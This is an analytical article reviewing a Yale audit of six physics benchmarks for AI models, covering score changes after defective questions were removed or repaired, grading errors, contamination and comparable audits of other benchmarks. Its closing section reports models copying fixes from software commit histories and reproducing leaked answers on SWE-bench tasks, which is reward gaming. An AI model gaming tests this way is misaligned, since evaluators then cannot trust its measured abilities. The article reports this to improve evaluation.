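| Benchmark | mean@4 before | mean@4 after | pass@4 before | pass@4 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 55.9% | 91.4% |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 34.0% | 95.4% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 24.0% | 95.9% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 85.0% | 93.9% |

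On these four benchmarks, the team removed the defective questions, used a new grader and ran the model again, so the before and after scores differ in their questions, grading and answers. The News International wrote that scores climbed after the flawed questions were fixed, but reviewers repaired questions only on the two other benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt.

Some arithmetic shows how much of each rise could have come from the removals alone. On HLE-Physics, the original grader accepted 382 of 808 attempts. If none of those 382 were on the 86 questions that the team later removed, then all of them were on the 116 that it kept. The score on those 116 questions would have been

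$$\frac{382}{4\times116}=\frac{95.5}{116}=82.3\%$$

without any change of grader or any new answers. This is the most that removal alone could have achieved. The same calculation for each benchmark gives:

| Benchmark | Attempts accepted before | Attempts at retained questions | Highest score from removal alone | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE-Physics | 382 of 808 | 464 | 82.3% | 78.7% |
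| PHYBench | 106 of 400 | 348 | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 52 of 400 | 296 | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 332 of 400 | 328 | 101.2% | 92.1% |

Removing questions is enough to explain the whole rise in the HLE-Physics score. Accepted attempts fell from 382 to 365, but the score rose because the total number of attempts counted fell much further.

It is right to leave out questions that have no correct reference answer. But the team chose the questions to remove from the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and removing any 86 of them would have raised its score by about as much, even if the questions had been sound. The corrected HLE-Physics score is therefore only as reliable as the labels. If all 13 disputed cases on HLE-Physics were model errors, and the model failed every attempt at them, putting them back would lower the score to 365 out of 516, or 71%.

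Removing questions could also have made the score too low. The four-star question needed only a new reference answer, $2-\sqrt2$, which the model had given. If the team had corrected such questions instead of removing them, the model would probably have gained credit for many of them.

Removing questions could have raised the PHYBench score by at most 4 points and the PRISM-Physics score by at most 5, but they rose by 64 and 82. Nearly all of each increase must have come from the new grading or some other difference between the runs. The 88 grader errors on these two benchmarks suggest that the grading was the main cause, so these increases depend less on judgments about which questions are fair.

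For UGPhysics, the calculation gives 101.2%, which is impossible. The original graders accepted 332 attempts, but only 328 attempts were at retained questions, so at least four of the accepted answers must have been to questions that the team later judged defective. The true number is probably larger. If the model did as well on the retained questions in the original runs as in the later ones, about 30 of the 72 attempts at defective questions were accepted.

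This contradicts a step in the preprint's argument. Ansari and colleagues write that a model is marked wrong on defective questions "no matter how it performs", and that no measured error rate can therefore be lower than the share of defective questions. On UGPhysics, the model's measured error rate was 17%, even though at least 18% of the questions were defective. Defects usually lower a strong model's score, but they don't set a strict upper limit on it.

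### The questions nobody reviewed

The audit kept all 252 questions that had an accepted answer in its runs, and it did not review them. They make up 70% of the 359 retained questions. On HLE-Physics, experts had reviewed only 12 of the 116 retained questions.

Undetected defects among the other 104 questions could make the score too low or too high. A wrong reference answer would deny the model credit for a correct answer, or give it credit for a wrong one that matched the reference. Undeserved credit seems more likely here, because the model had already given an accepted answer to each of these questions.

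The effect is probably small. Suppose that ten of the 104 were defective and that the model got credit on every attempt at them. Excluding them would lower its corrected score from 78.7% to 76.7%. Checking even 30 of the accepted answers would have shown whether such an assumption is realistic, and would have taken much less work than the 446 reviews the team carried out.

The pass@4 scores are less informative than they seem. In the audit run, the grader accepted an answer to 104 of the 116 retained HLE-Physics questions, and the reviewers decided that the model had also been right on four others. So the model had already succeeded on 108 of these questions, or 93%, before anyone calculated a corrected score. The later pass@4 of 91.4% confirms that the model could succeed again, but most of that information was already in the labels. The mean@4 is more informative because the audit run did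 not measure how consistently the model succeeds.

The scores also rose on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, where reviewers examined every question in the selected sets. Reviewing only the model's failures is therefore unlikely to fully explain the higher scores.

### Comparing one model with another

The team scored all three frontier models on the same retained questions, and the corrections changed how the models compare. The new grading nearly eliminated Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on PHYBench, which had come largely from the original grading program rejecting correct formulas.

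The corrected scores are fairer than the original ones on that point, but they are biased in favor of GPT-5.6-Sol. The reviewers checked only the questions it had failed, which removed the defects that hurt it most but may have left others. If it had answered no to the question about the damped particle, as the reference answer did, the question would have stayed in the set, and a rival that gave the better-supported answer, yes, would have lost marks. Reviewing the failures of all three models would have removed much of this advantage.

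The models also worked under different conditions on HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, their makers' coding agents, with tools enabled. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools on any benchmark. Its lower original score doesn't show that it knows less physics, because a model that can run a program to check an integral has an advantage over one that can't.

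Small differences between high scores mean little. Chance in which questions were selected could alone move a score of 78.7% on 116 questions by up to about 7 points in either direction, and a score of 90% on 87 questions by about 6. The preprint cites a related point by Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, who study language model evaluation. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same fraction of a model's remaining errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes roughly ten times as much data. The corrected benchmarks have fewer questions and models score closer to 100% on them, so the corrections make the scores more accurate but less useful for telling strong models apart.

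### Contamination and web search

Contamination could also explain a high corrected score, especially on the three exercise-based benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. GPT-5.6-Sol scored above 90% on all three after correction, partly because their questions are easier than those on HLE-Physics, but familiarity with the questions could also have contributed.

Contamination can't easily explain the rise in the scores, because the same model took the test before and after the corrections. Anything it remembered from training was available both times.

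The rejected questions also provide some evidence against the simplest form of memorisation. A model that had memorised the benchmark's answers would have given $-\sqrt2$ for the four stars and zero for the flowing medium, and the grader would probably have accepted both. GPT-5.6-Sol instead gave the correct answers, which differ from the published ones. This doesn't exclude subtler contamination, such as learning a method from a similar exercise in another book or memorising some of the reference answers that are correct.

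Web search raises a similar problem on HLE-Physics, the only one of the four benchmarks where the model had tools, because it could have looked up the exam's published answers. Ansari and colleagues do not specify whether the tools in Codex and Claude Code included web search. Tool access can't account for the higher HLE-Physics score, since GPT-5.6-Sol had tools in the scored runs both before and after the corrections. The model also can't have been copying answers routinely, because in the original scored runs, with tools available every time, the grader rejected all four of its attempts at 89 of the 202 questions.

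Searches may still have helped occasionally. Physicists can look things up at work, so a test that allows search can be realistic, but it measures something different from what the model can work out unaided. Publishing the tool settings and a log of any searches would let readers tell which answers the model reached without searching.

Ansari and colleagues rest their main argument on the expert-written benchmarks to limit the risk of contamination, but these include HLE-Physics, which has the most model errors and the most disputes over whether the model was responsible. Removing questions can also fully account for its rise in score. The three exercise-based benchmarks have larger gains from grading and fewer disputed model errors, but a higher risk of contamination.

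Unpublished problems avoid the worst of the contamination risk. The abstract of TheoPhysEval, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, says that GPT-6 Astra could search the literature and write programs when it got its near-perfect score. But it could not find these particular answers online. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6-Sol, so its result doesn't confirm any of the corrected scores, but it weakens the argument that models can reach such scores on closed-ended physics questions only by remembering the answers.

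## Repairing the research-level questions: CMT-Benchmark and CritPt

Specialists reviewed every question in the selected CMT-Benchmark and CritPt sets, including those the model had answered correctly. They found defects in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges. They tried to repair these 51 instead of removing them, and excluded only the three they could not repair.

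GPT-5.6-Sol's mean@4 on CMT-Benchmark then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt it reached 87.5%, compared with 32.3% on the public leaderboard. The repairs account for most of the rise on CMT-Benchmark but little of the rise on CritPt.

### One specialist per question

Reviewers chose questions that matched their expertise, and one reviewer handled each question. For CritPt, every reviewer was either a faculty member or a researcher endorsed by a faculty supervisor. The reviewer checked the question and the reference answer, including any numerical calculations, and made a repair if there was a defensible one. The project team then looked over the result. Repairs could correct errors and state missing assumptions, but they were not supposed to make the physics easier.

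The Yale reviewers had to solve every CritPt challenge themselves because Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, keep its reference answers private. Since the reviewers couldn't check the official answers, all 21 defects they found are in the questions. On CMT-Benchmark they could check both questions and answers, which may be one reason they found defects in 60% of its questions and only 38% of CritPt's.

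Each question had only one reviewer, so the reliability of these judgments can't be estimated from how often reviewers disagreed. On the other four benchmarks, two students gave conflicting labels more than a quarter of the time. A specialist is probably more reliable than a student working outside their field, but the CMT-Benchmark and CritPt problems are also much harder.

Reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. This matters most for CritPt, where the reviewer's own answer became the standard. If a language model helped derive that answer and made a mistake the reviewer missed, a tested model that made the same mistake would get credit for it. Ansari and colleagues do not report how many reviewers used AI tools, or which ones.

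Reviewing every question showed that models had answers accepted on defective questions, which a review of failures alone would have missed. In the original CMT-Benchmark runs, GPT-5.6-Sol had at least one accepted answer on 36 of the 50 questions. Only 20 questions were sound, so at least 16 of the 36 were defective. For Kimi K3, another model the team tested, the same calculation gives at least 20 of 40.

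So the 252 questions on the other four benchmarks that nobody reviewed, because the model had passed them, could contain many more defects than the rejected questions alone suggest. Their defect rate may still be lower than CMT-Benchmark's, because reviewers will probably flag smaller gaps when they can fix a question by adding a sentence than when they can only discard it.

### A factor of four in the Kitaev model

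CritPt challenge 44 is about the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theory of magnetism that physicists can solve exactly. Tiny quantum magnets called spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb. Each spin has three neighbours, and the links to them are labelled $x$, $y$ and $z$. Two spins joined by an $x$ link interact only through their $x$ components, and the other links work the same way. A spin can't minimise the energy of all three links at once, so the spins never form an ordinary magnetic pattern, even at zero temperature.

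The challenge specifies a lattice of 3 by 2 repeating cells, with opposite edges joined so that there is no boundary. Each cell contains two spins, which makes 12 in all. The strength of every interaction is 1. The solver has to find how many states share the lowest energy, how many of those are flux-free, and what the energy is to three decimal places. (Each hexagon has a conserved quantity that is either $+1$ or $-1$, and in a flux-free state it is $+1$ everywhere.)

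The original question did not write out the Hamiltonian, the expression that gives the system's energy. Physicists write it in two ways. Some use Pauli matrices, $\sigma$, for which a measurement gives $+1$ or $-1$. Others use spin operators, $S=\sigma/2$, for which it gives $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. For two spins joined by a single $z$ link of strength 1, the two versions are

$$-\sigma_1^z\sigma_2^z \quad\text{with lowest energy } -1, \qquad\qquad -S_1^zS_2^z=-\tfrac14\,\sigma_1^z\sigma_2^z \quad\text{with lowest energy } -\tfrac14$$

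Choosing spin operators shrinks every term in the full Hamiltonian, and therefore every energy, by a factor of four. The same states tie for the lowest energy in both versions, so the first two answers do not depend on the choice, but the third does. A solver could do all the physics correctly with spin operators and still report a quarter of the expected energy.

The reviewer repaired the question by writing out the Hamiltonian with Pauli matrices:

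$$H=-\sum_{\alpha=x,y,z}\ \sum_{\alpha\text{ links}}\sigma_i^\alpha\sigma_j^\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ stands for each of the three labels in turn, and $i$ and $j$ are the two spins that a link joins.

A question that asks for three decimal places should specify its units of energy. A specialist might take the model's name to imply Pauli matrices, which Alexei Kitaev used when he introduced it, but physicists who apply the model to real materials usually write it with spin operators. The repair doesn't change the difficulty of the calculation. With 12 spins there are only 4,096 basis states, so a short program can check the answer directly.

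### Three gaps in an Ising question

The example from CMT-Benchmark needed more work, and the reviewer changed its reference answer as well as its wording. It concerns the quantum Ising model, in which neighbouring spins lower their energy by pointing the same way, up or down:

$$H=-\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i^z\sigma_j^z+\sum_i\left(h\,\sigma_i^x+g\,\sigma_i^z\right)$$

The field $h$ pulls the spins sideways. The field $g$ favours one of the two directions, which is down if $g$ is positive. The solver has to decide which of four statements are correct at zero temperature:

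| Statement | Original reference answer | GPT-5.6-Sol on the original | Corrected reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) At $h=1$ and $g=0$, the excitation energy vanishes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| (b) There is a symmetry-breaking transition at a finite value of $h$ | Not correct | Correct | Correct, with $g=0$ added |
| (c) At $h=10$ and $g=1$, the correlator of $\sigma^z$ vanishes exponentially with distance | Correct | Not correct | Correct, for the connected correlator |
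| (d) At $h=0.1$ and $g=1$, the correlator of $\sigma^x$ vanishes as a power law | Not correct | Not correct | Not correct |

Statement (a) depends on the shape of the lattice. In a one-dimensional chain, the sideways field destroys the spins' common direction at exactly $h=1$, where the energy needed to excite the system falls to zero. On a square grid, this happens at about $h=3.04$. Even for a chain, it would happen at $h=2$ if the first sum counted every pair of neighbours twice, which is a possible reading of the notation. The original question gave neither the dimension nor the counting rule, and the repair specifies both.

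Statement (c) has a different problem. A correlator measures how closely two spins are related by averaging their product, here $\langle\sigma_i^z\sigma_j^z\rangle$. With $g=1$, the field tilts every spin slightly downward. Two spins at opposite ends of a long chain are then a little more likely to match than not, even though neither affects the other. The connected correlator removes this background by subtracting the square of $m$, the average value of a single spin:

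$$\langle\sigma_i^z\sigma_j^z\rangle-m^2$$

It does vanish exponentially with distance, while the ordinary correlator levels off. For a chain with the values in the question, each spin averages roughly $-0.12$, so the ordinary correlator settles near 0.015 instead of zero.

Physicists often say "correlator" when they mean the connected correlator, and the writer of the original reference answer probably meant that too, since the answer included (c). The model took the formula literally and rejected the statement. Specifying the connected correlator makes the wording match the writer's answer.

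The change to (b) is more debatable. At $g=0$ the model is symmetric between up and down. Below the critical $h$ the spins still settle into one direction, breaking the symmetry. If $g$ is not zero, the field sets the direction and there is no transition. The original reference answer left (b) out, which would be right if the statement covered every value of $g$. The reviewer made the statement clear by adding $g=0$, but may have changed its intended meaning.

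GPT-5.6-Sol answered the repaired question with (a), (b) and (c), matching the corrected reference answer. Its physics was consistent throughout, since it was right both to reject (c) for the ordinary correlator and to accept it for the connected one.

### Scores before and after the repairs

Besides the three models it tested on all six benchmarks, the Yale team ran three open models, whose weights anyone can download, on the expert-written ones. Kimi K3 is the strongest of these, GLM-5.3-Flash is built for speed and Qwen3.8-27B is mid-sized. All scores in the table are averages over several attempts, and the tools are those used in the team's own runs:

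| Model | Tools | CMT-Benchmark before | CMT-Benchmark after | CritPt before | CritPt after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Yes | 61.0% | 87.2% | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 53.5% | 85.2% | 28.6% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 61.5% | 84.2% | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 50.5% | 78.1% | 17.7% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 45.0% | 60.7% | 15.4% | 40.3% |
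| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 27.5% | 54.6% | 5.4% | 28.2% |

The CMT-Benchmark results are the easiest in the study to interpret because the team used the same LLM judge throughout, kept 49 of the 50 questions, and changed only the questions and reference answers. GPT-5.6-Sol had 122 accepted attempts out of 200 before the repairs and 171 out of 196 after. The 20 sound questions stayed the same, so apart from chance, the 49 additional accepted attempts came from questions that the specialists had corrected. After the repairs, the model solved 48 of the 49 questions at least once.

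These scores also avoid one bias of the other four benchmarks, where the team removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Here the reviewers checked every question, so the selection does not favour any model. Scores on CMT-Benchmark rose by 23 to 32 points for five of the six models and by 16 points for the sixth, GLM-5.3-Flash.

The corrections did not change the order of the models on CritPt, but they widened the gaps between them. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 15 points on the leaderboard to 33 after the corrections. CritPt therefore still separates models well, unlike the three exercise-based benchmarks, on which the strongest models now score nearly the same.

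### Where CritPt's 55 points came from

The Yale team scored GPT-5.6-Sol on CritPt before it repaired any questions, which makes it possible to split the rise into two steps:

| Evaluation | Questions | Accepted attempts | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public leaderboard, original wording | 70 | 113 of 350 | 32.3% |
| Audit's procedure, original wording | 56 | 185 of 224 | 82.6% |
| Audit's procedure, after repairs | 54 | 189 of 216 | 87.5% |

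About 50 of the 55 points came before anyone changed the text of a question. The last step included removing two questions as well as repairing 19. The repairs themselves added between 2 and 6 points, depending on how the model had done on the two removed questions.

Repairs could add so little because the model usually filled the gaps as the specialists did. It solved 49 of the 56 challenges at least once in their original wording. Only 35 were free of defects, so it must have given the specialist's answer to at least 14 of the 21 defective ones.

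The first step combined several changes. The team used 56 questions instead of 70, gave the model tools, replaced the official answers with its own and used a different grader. GPT-5.6-Sol ran at Max reasoning effort both times.

The choice of questions can explain only a small part of the difference in scores. If all 113 accepted attempts on the leaderboard were at the 56 questions that the team later reviewed, the original score on those questions would have been 113 out of 280, or 40.4%. The team left out the other 14 because it lacked the expertise to review them, not because of how the model had done on them. Even if the model had failed every attempt at those 14, the audit's procedure would have given it 66% on the full set.

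Access to tools is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, the leaderboard runs the models without an agent harness, the software that lets a model execute programs and work through a task in many steps. The Yale team ran GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex, where it could write code to check an integral or find the energies of 12 spins.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools and ran at High reasoning effort in both evaluations, so differences in tools or effort don't explain why its score tripled, from 17.7% to 54.6%. Favourable selection of questions could have raised the original score to 23% at most, so more than 30 points must have come from the answers, the grading and the repairs. Qwen3.8-27B, also without tools, rose from 5.4% to 28.2%. The team did not publish either model's scores on the unrepaired questions. The repairs may have helped these models more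 than they helped GPT-5.6-Sol, since a weaker model is probably worse at guessing a missing assumption.

Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), which divides a physics problem among several AI agents, gives a rough measure of what extra software can do under the original grading. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the original CritPt from 17.7% to 31.4%, Kimi K2.6's from 8.0% to 21.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 8.6% to 15.7%. These are large gains for such hard problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points higher in the Yale evaluation without such help.

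The remaining possible causes are the reference answers and the grading, and the six models' scores fit this explanation fairly well. For five of the models, the leaderboard score is between 32% and 38% of the corrected score, whether or not the model had tools. For Qwen3.8-27B, it is 19%. The five ratios are roughly what we would expect if the original evaluation rejected about two in three correct answers, regardless of the model. If tools were the main cause, the models that gained access to them should have improved by a larger factor than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they improved by a slightly smaller one.

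The opposite explanation is that the Yale judge was too generous, but Qwen3.8-27B's low score limits how much this could explain. If the judge accepted the same share of wrong answers from every model, that share could not be more than 28.2%, because only 28.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers were accepted, right and wrong together. Even at that rate, GPT-5.6-Sol would have to be right on about 83% of its attempts to reach 87.5%. A judge that was equally lenient with every model therefore can't account for most of the gap. The judge may have been more lenient with strong models, however, since their wrong answers are more plausible and could be accepted more often.

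Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap reflects differences in evaluation rather than flaws in the questions, and they compare it to the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. The conclusion is well supported, but the comparison goes further than the evidence. Wrong official answers would produce the same gap, and the study counts those as benchmark errors, not grader errors.

### What the official answers would settle

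CritPt's grading server returns only a total score, so testers can't see which answers it rejected or why. When the model and the Yale specialist agree on a result and the server would reject it, there are three possibilities:

- The official answer is wrong.
- The official answer is right, and the server failed to recognise an equivalent one.
- The official answer is right, and the model and the specialist made the same mistake.

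Only the last of these would be the model's fault. It is probably uncommon, because a specialist and a model would have to reach the same wrong number or formula for a research-level problem. It is more likely if the specialist had help from an AI model.

The Yale team could narrow this down without revealing the official answers by submitting its own answers to the server, as if a model had written them, for the 35 reviewed challenges that needed no repair. If the server accepted nearly all of them, the specialists' answers would match the official ones, and the low leaderboard scores would have to come from the models' lack of tools or the way they wrote their answers. If it rejected many, the official answers, the server or the specialists would be at fault, and someone with access to the official answers would have to compare the two sets. Ansari and colleagues do not report such a test.

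The auditors offer their corrected questions and answers for use in future evaluations. Publishing them lets other physicists check the answers but brings back the risk of contamination.

### Other corrected versions of CritPt

Anthropic separately had physicists correct CritPt. Ansari and colleagues cite the company's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes expert corrections to 31 of the benchmark's questions. On CritPt-Corrected, Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% accuracy over 16 attempts at each question.

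The number of corrections is similar to Yale's, since 21 defects in 56 questions would correspond to about 26 in 70. The scores are not directly comparable, because the model, the judge and the set of corrected questions all differ. Anthropic also has an interest in its own model scoring well, and CritPt-Corrected is internal, so outsiders can't examine it. Still, two groups working separately found defects in a large share of the questions and measured scores close to 88%. Comparing which questions each group corrected would provide stronger evidence than the similar scores do.

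Scores on the original benchmark have barely changed in the meantime. By late 2026, the highest was 35.7%, for Claude Fable 5.2, and raising that model's reasoning effort from High to its best setting added less than 3 points. Very hard questions could keep every model's score to about a third, but so could faulty reference answers or grading, which a more capable model could not overcome.

CritPt's makers have since released a revised version, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that the makers and other physicists reviewed the 70 challenges to correct underspecified questions, errors and typos. It does not say how many challenges changed or whether any official answers did, and it does not link the revision to the Yale or Anthropic audits. But the revision does mean that the makers, who can see the official answers, agree that the benchmark had defects.

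In November 2026, Artificial Analysis also adopted changes from CritPt's makers meant to make the grading more robust, and regraded every model's answers on v2. This fits the idea that a grading server can reject correct answers, but there are no figures for how many scores changed or in which direction.

Models now take the test in an offline Linux sandbox with Python and standard scientific software. They have at most 50 turns and must submit a derivation along with a final answer in the problem's code template. The server grades only complete submissions, so a model gets a zero if it runs out of turns or a provider's safety filter blocks its answer. The lack of internet access removes one of the doubts raised by the Yale runs, in which at least Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash could search the web.

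The best evidence from v2 comes from the 30 challenges that Artificial Analysis leaves out of its overall model ranking. It excluded them, keeping a hard subset of 40, because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts when v2 came out. Each of those models must therefore have scored at least 30 out of 70, or 43%, on the full revised set, before counting any successes on the 40 harder challenges. That minimum is higher than any model's score on the original. Unlike the Yale and Anthropic results, this evidence rests on official answers and the official server.

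This minimum is still far below 87.5%. It also doesn't show how much each change mattered, because v2 introduced the new wording and the tools together. Running a few models on v2 without tools, or on the original with the same tools, would separate the effect of the tools from the rest.

Scores on the hard subset will look much lower than scores on all 70 challenges, so the two are not comparable. A model that solves half of the hard subset and all 30 of the easier challenges scores 50% on the subset and 71% on the full set.

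## What audits of other AI benchmarks found

As in physics, reviewers have found many defects in benchmarks for mathematics and programming, and fewer in tests of general knowledge. The rates are hard to compare because some teams checked every question and others checked only those that models had failed, where defects are more common.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Reviewers | Defective | Scores and order of models after correction |
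| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 | Two outside expert teams, then in-house specialists | About 26% of text-only questions, with others undecided | Up 8 to 12 points, same order |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | An AI-assisted review, then people | 42% | Changelog gives no comparison |
| SciCode | All 65 test problems | The four researchers who ran the audit | 91% of problems could reject correct work | Up 29 to 40 points on subproblems, order changed |
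| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, all often failed | At least six engineers per task | 59% of those checked | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by an automated filter | AI agents with a researcher, and five engineers per task | 27% to 34% of all tasks | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| MMLU | 69 of 5,406, where 12 models all contradicted the key | Two researchers and an earlier expert review | 63, with 6 undecided | Up about 1 point, same order |

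### Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which Ansari and colleagues cite, concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts checked each question, AI models attempted it eight times, and in-house reviewers made the decision. They accepted 668 questions as written. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and specialists chose between or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions, while another 689 remained unresolved.

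Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders ignore, so these counts don't show that 73% of the exam was defective. A better estimate comes from GPT-5.2's scores, which rose 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed and 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they made up $9.95/38.0=26\%$ of the set. Four of the other six models in the results also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%.

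One of the physics repairs concerns an exciton, an electron bound to the positive "hole" it leaves behind in a semiconductor. The original solution mixed up the binding energy with two other energies and arrived at a negative Rydberg energy, the constant that sets the scale of the binding. The corrected numbers fit the standard formula for a two-dimensional material, in which level $n$ has the binding energy

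$$E_b(n)=\frac{\mathrm{Ry}^*}{(n-\tfrac12)^2}$$

A binding energy of 2 eV at the lowest level gives $\mathrm{Ry}^*=0.5$ eV, and the third level then has 0.08 eV.

Another repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts when one model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips use different routines for the two jobs, and these round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, the theoretical value. An engineer running the test could well see the original result, so the new answer may penalise a model that answers according to what happens in practice.

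Among the physics questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged only 30% of the problem statements valid and left most of the others undecided. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a closer review of 99 text-only physics questions from the exam that required several steps of reasoning. The reviewers found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible, and later dropped another 11 questions, some of them ill-posed.

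Even 27 in 99 (27%) is well below the 43% that the Yale team found defective. The audits selected questions differently, but the gap probably arises largely because the Yale team counted missing assumptions as defects. If 16% of its 202 questions had wrong answers, those would account for about 32 of the 86 defects, and the other 54 would be of more disputable kinds.

The corrections did not change the order of the seven models on the full exam. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third to first. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained less than most of its rivals.

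Leaderboards have begun to replace the original exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes a refined set, HLE-Diamond, in its main index and lists the original as a legacy test.

### FrontierMath and SciCode

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12 in the June release, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

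Epoch AI corrected or removed a slightly smaller share of FrontierMath's research-level problems (19 of the 50 in Tier 4) than of its easier ones (128 of 300). As with CritPt, keeping the problems secret protected them from contamination but prevented most mathematicians from checking them. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

SciCode tests whether models can turn scientific theory into working programs. Each main problem is a chain of subproblems, and a model solves it only by passing the tests for every one. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 263 defects in the 65 test problems, including 192 that could cause a correct program to fail. They estimate that 150 of those 192 require specialist knowledge to notice. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected defects in 63 of the other 64.

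The most common scientific defect was an unstated convention, as in the Kitaev question from CritPt. One SciCode problem asks for a program that splits a matrix $A$ into an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and a triangular matrix $R$. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones with $-1$ as its last entry, then $D^2$ is the identity and

$$A=QR=(QD)(DR)$$

Both pairs are valid, and which one a program returns depends on a natural choice about when to stop the calculation, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests required agreement to about one part in $10^{15}$, and ordinary rounding errors can be larger than that.

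Hu and colleagues also tightened eight tests that were too lenient. One was supposed to check six steps of an algorithm, but its starting data were so symmetrical that the algorithm had to break down after four.

They ran twelve models on the old and new versions with the same software, so the corrections explain the difference in scores, apart from chance and small set-up changes for two models. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 58.2% to 98.3% on subproblems and from 23.4% to 92.2% on main problems. The defects affected 58 of the 64 main problems but did not always cause correct programs to fail. If they had, no model could have passed more than six main problems on the old version, and the best passed 17.

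The model rankings also changed. Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth on subproblems, and Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on main problems. Some of the original ranking may have been due to chance, because most models had only one run and Seed 2.1 Pro had led GPT-5.6-Sol by only two problems.

These scores come from a version of the corrected test that gives the model an expert-written explanation of the theory. Without that explanation, three strong models solved only 52% to 66% of the main problems. On one problem, all three replaced the unusual equations in the question with the textbook version, much as GPT-5.6-Sol added reciprocals in the vacuum-diagram problem. The four researchers did all the reviewing themselves, so their corrections still lack an outside check.

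### Broken programming tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro use tasks from real software projects. A model has to change the code to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to replace a faulty set. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which still found problems. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or at least about 16% of the full set. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mentioned, so a program could do everything the instructions asked and still fail.

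Some models passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests needed a parameter that the instructions did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning contained information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, over as many as 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions. A defective task can thus favour a model that has seen the answer over one that solves the task as written. Such contamination raises scores, whereas the Yale team mostly found problems that lowered them.

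OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Engineers working separately judged 249 to be broken. They formed their own view of each task before reading the AI analysis, a safeguard that the protocol for the 250 physics cases lacked.

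The filter could have missed some broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy because their tests are too lenient.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, can explain part of this.

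Copying can also inflate scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that an audit by the coding company Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

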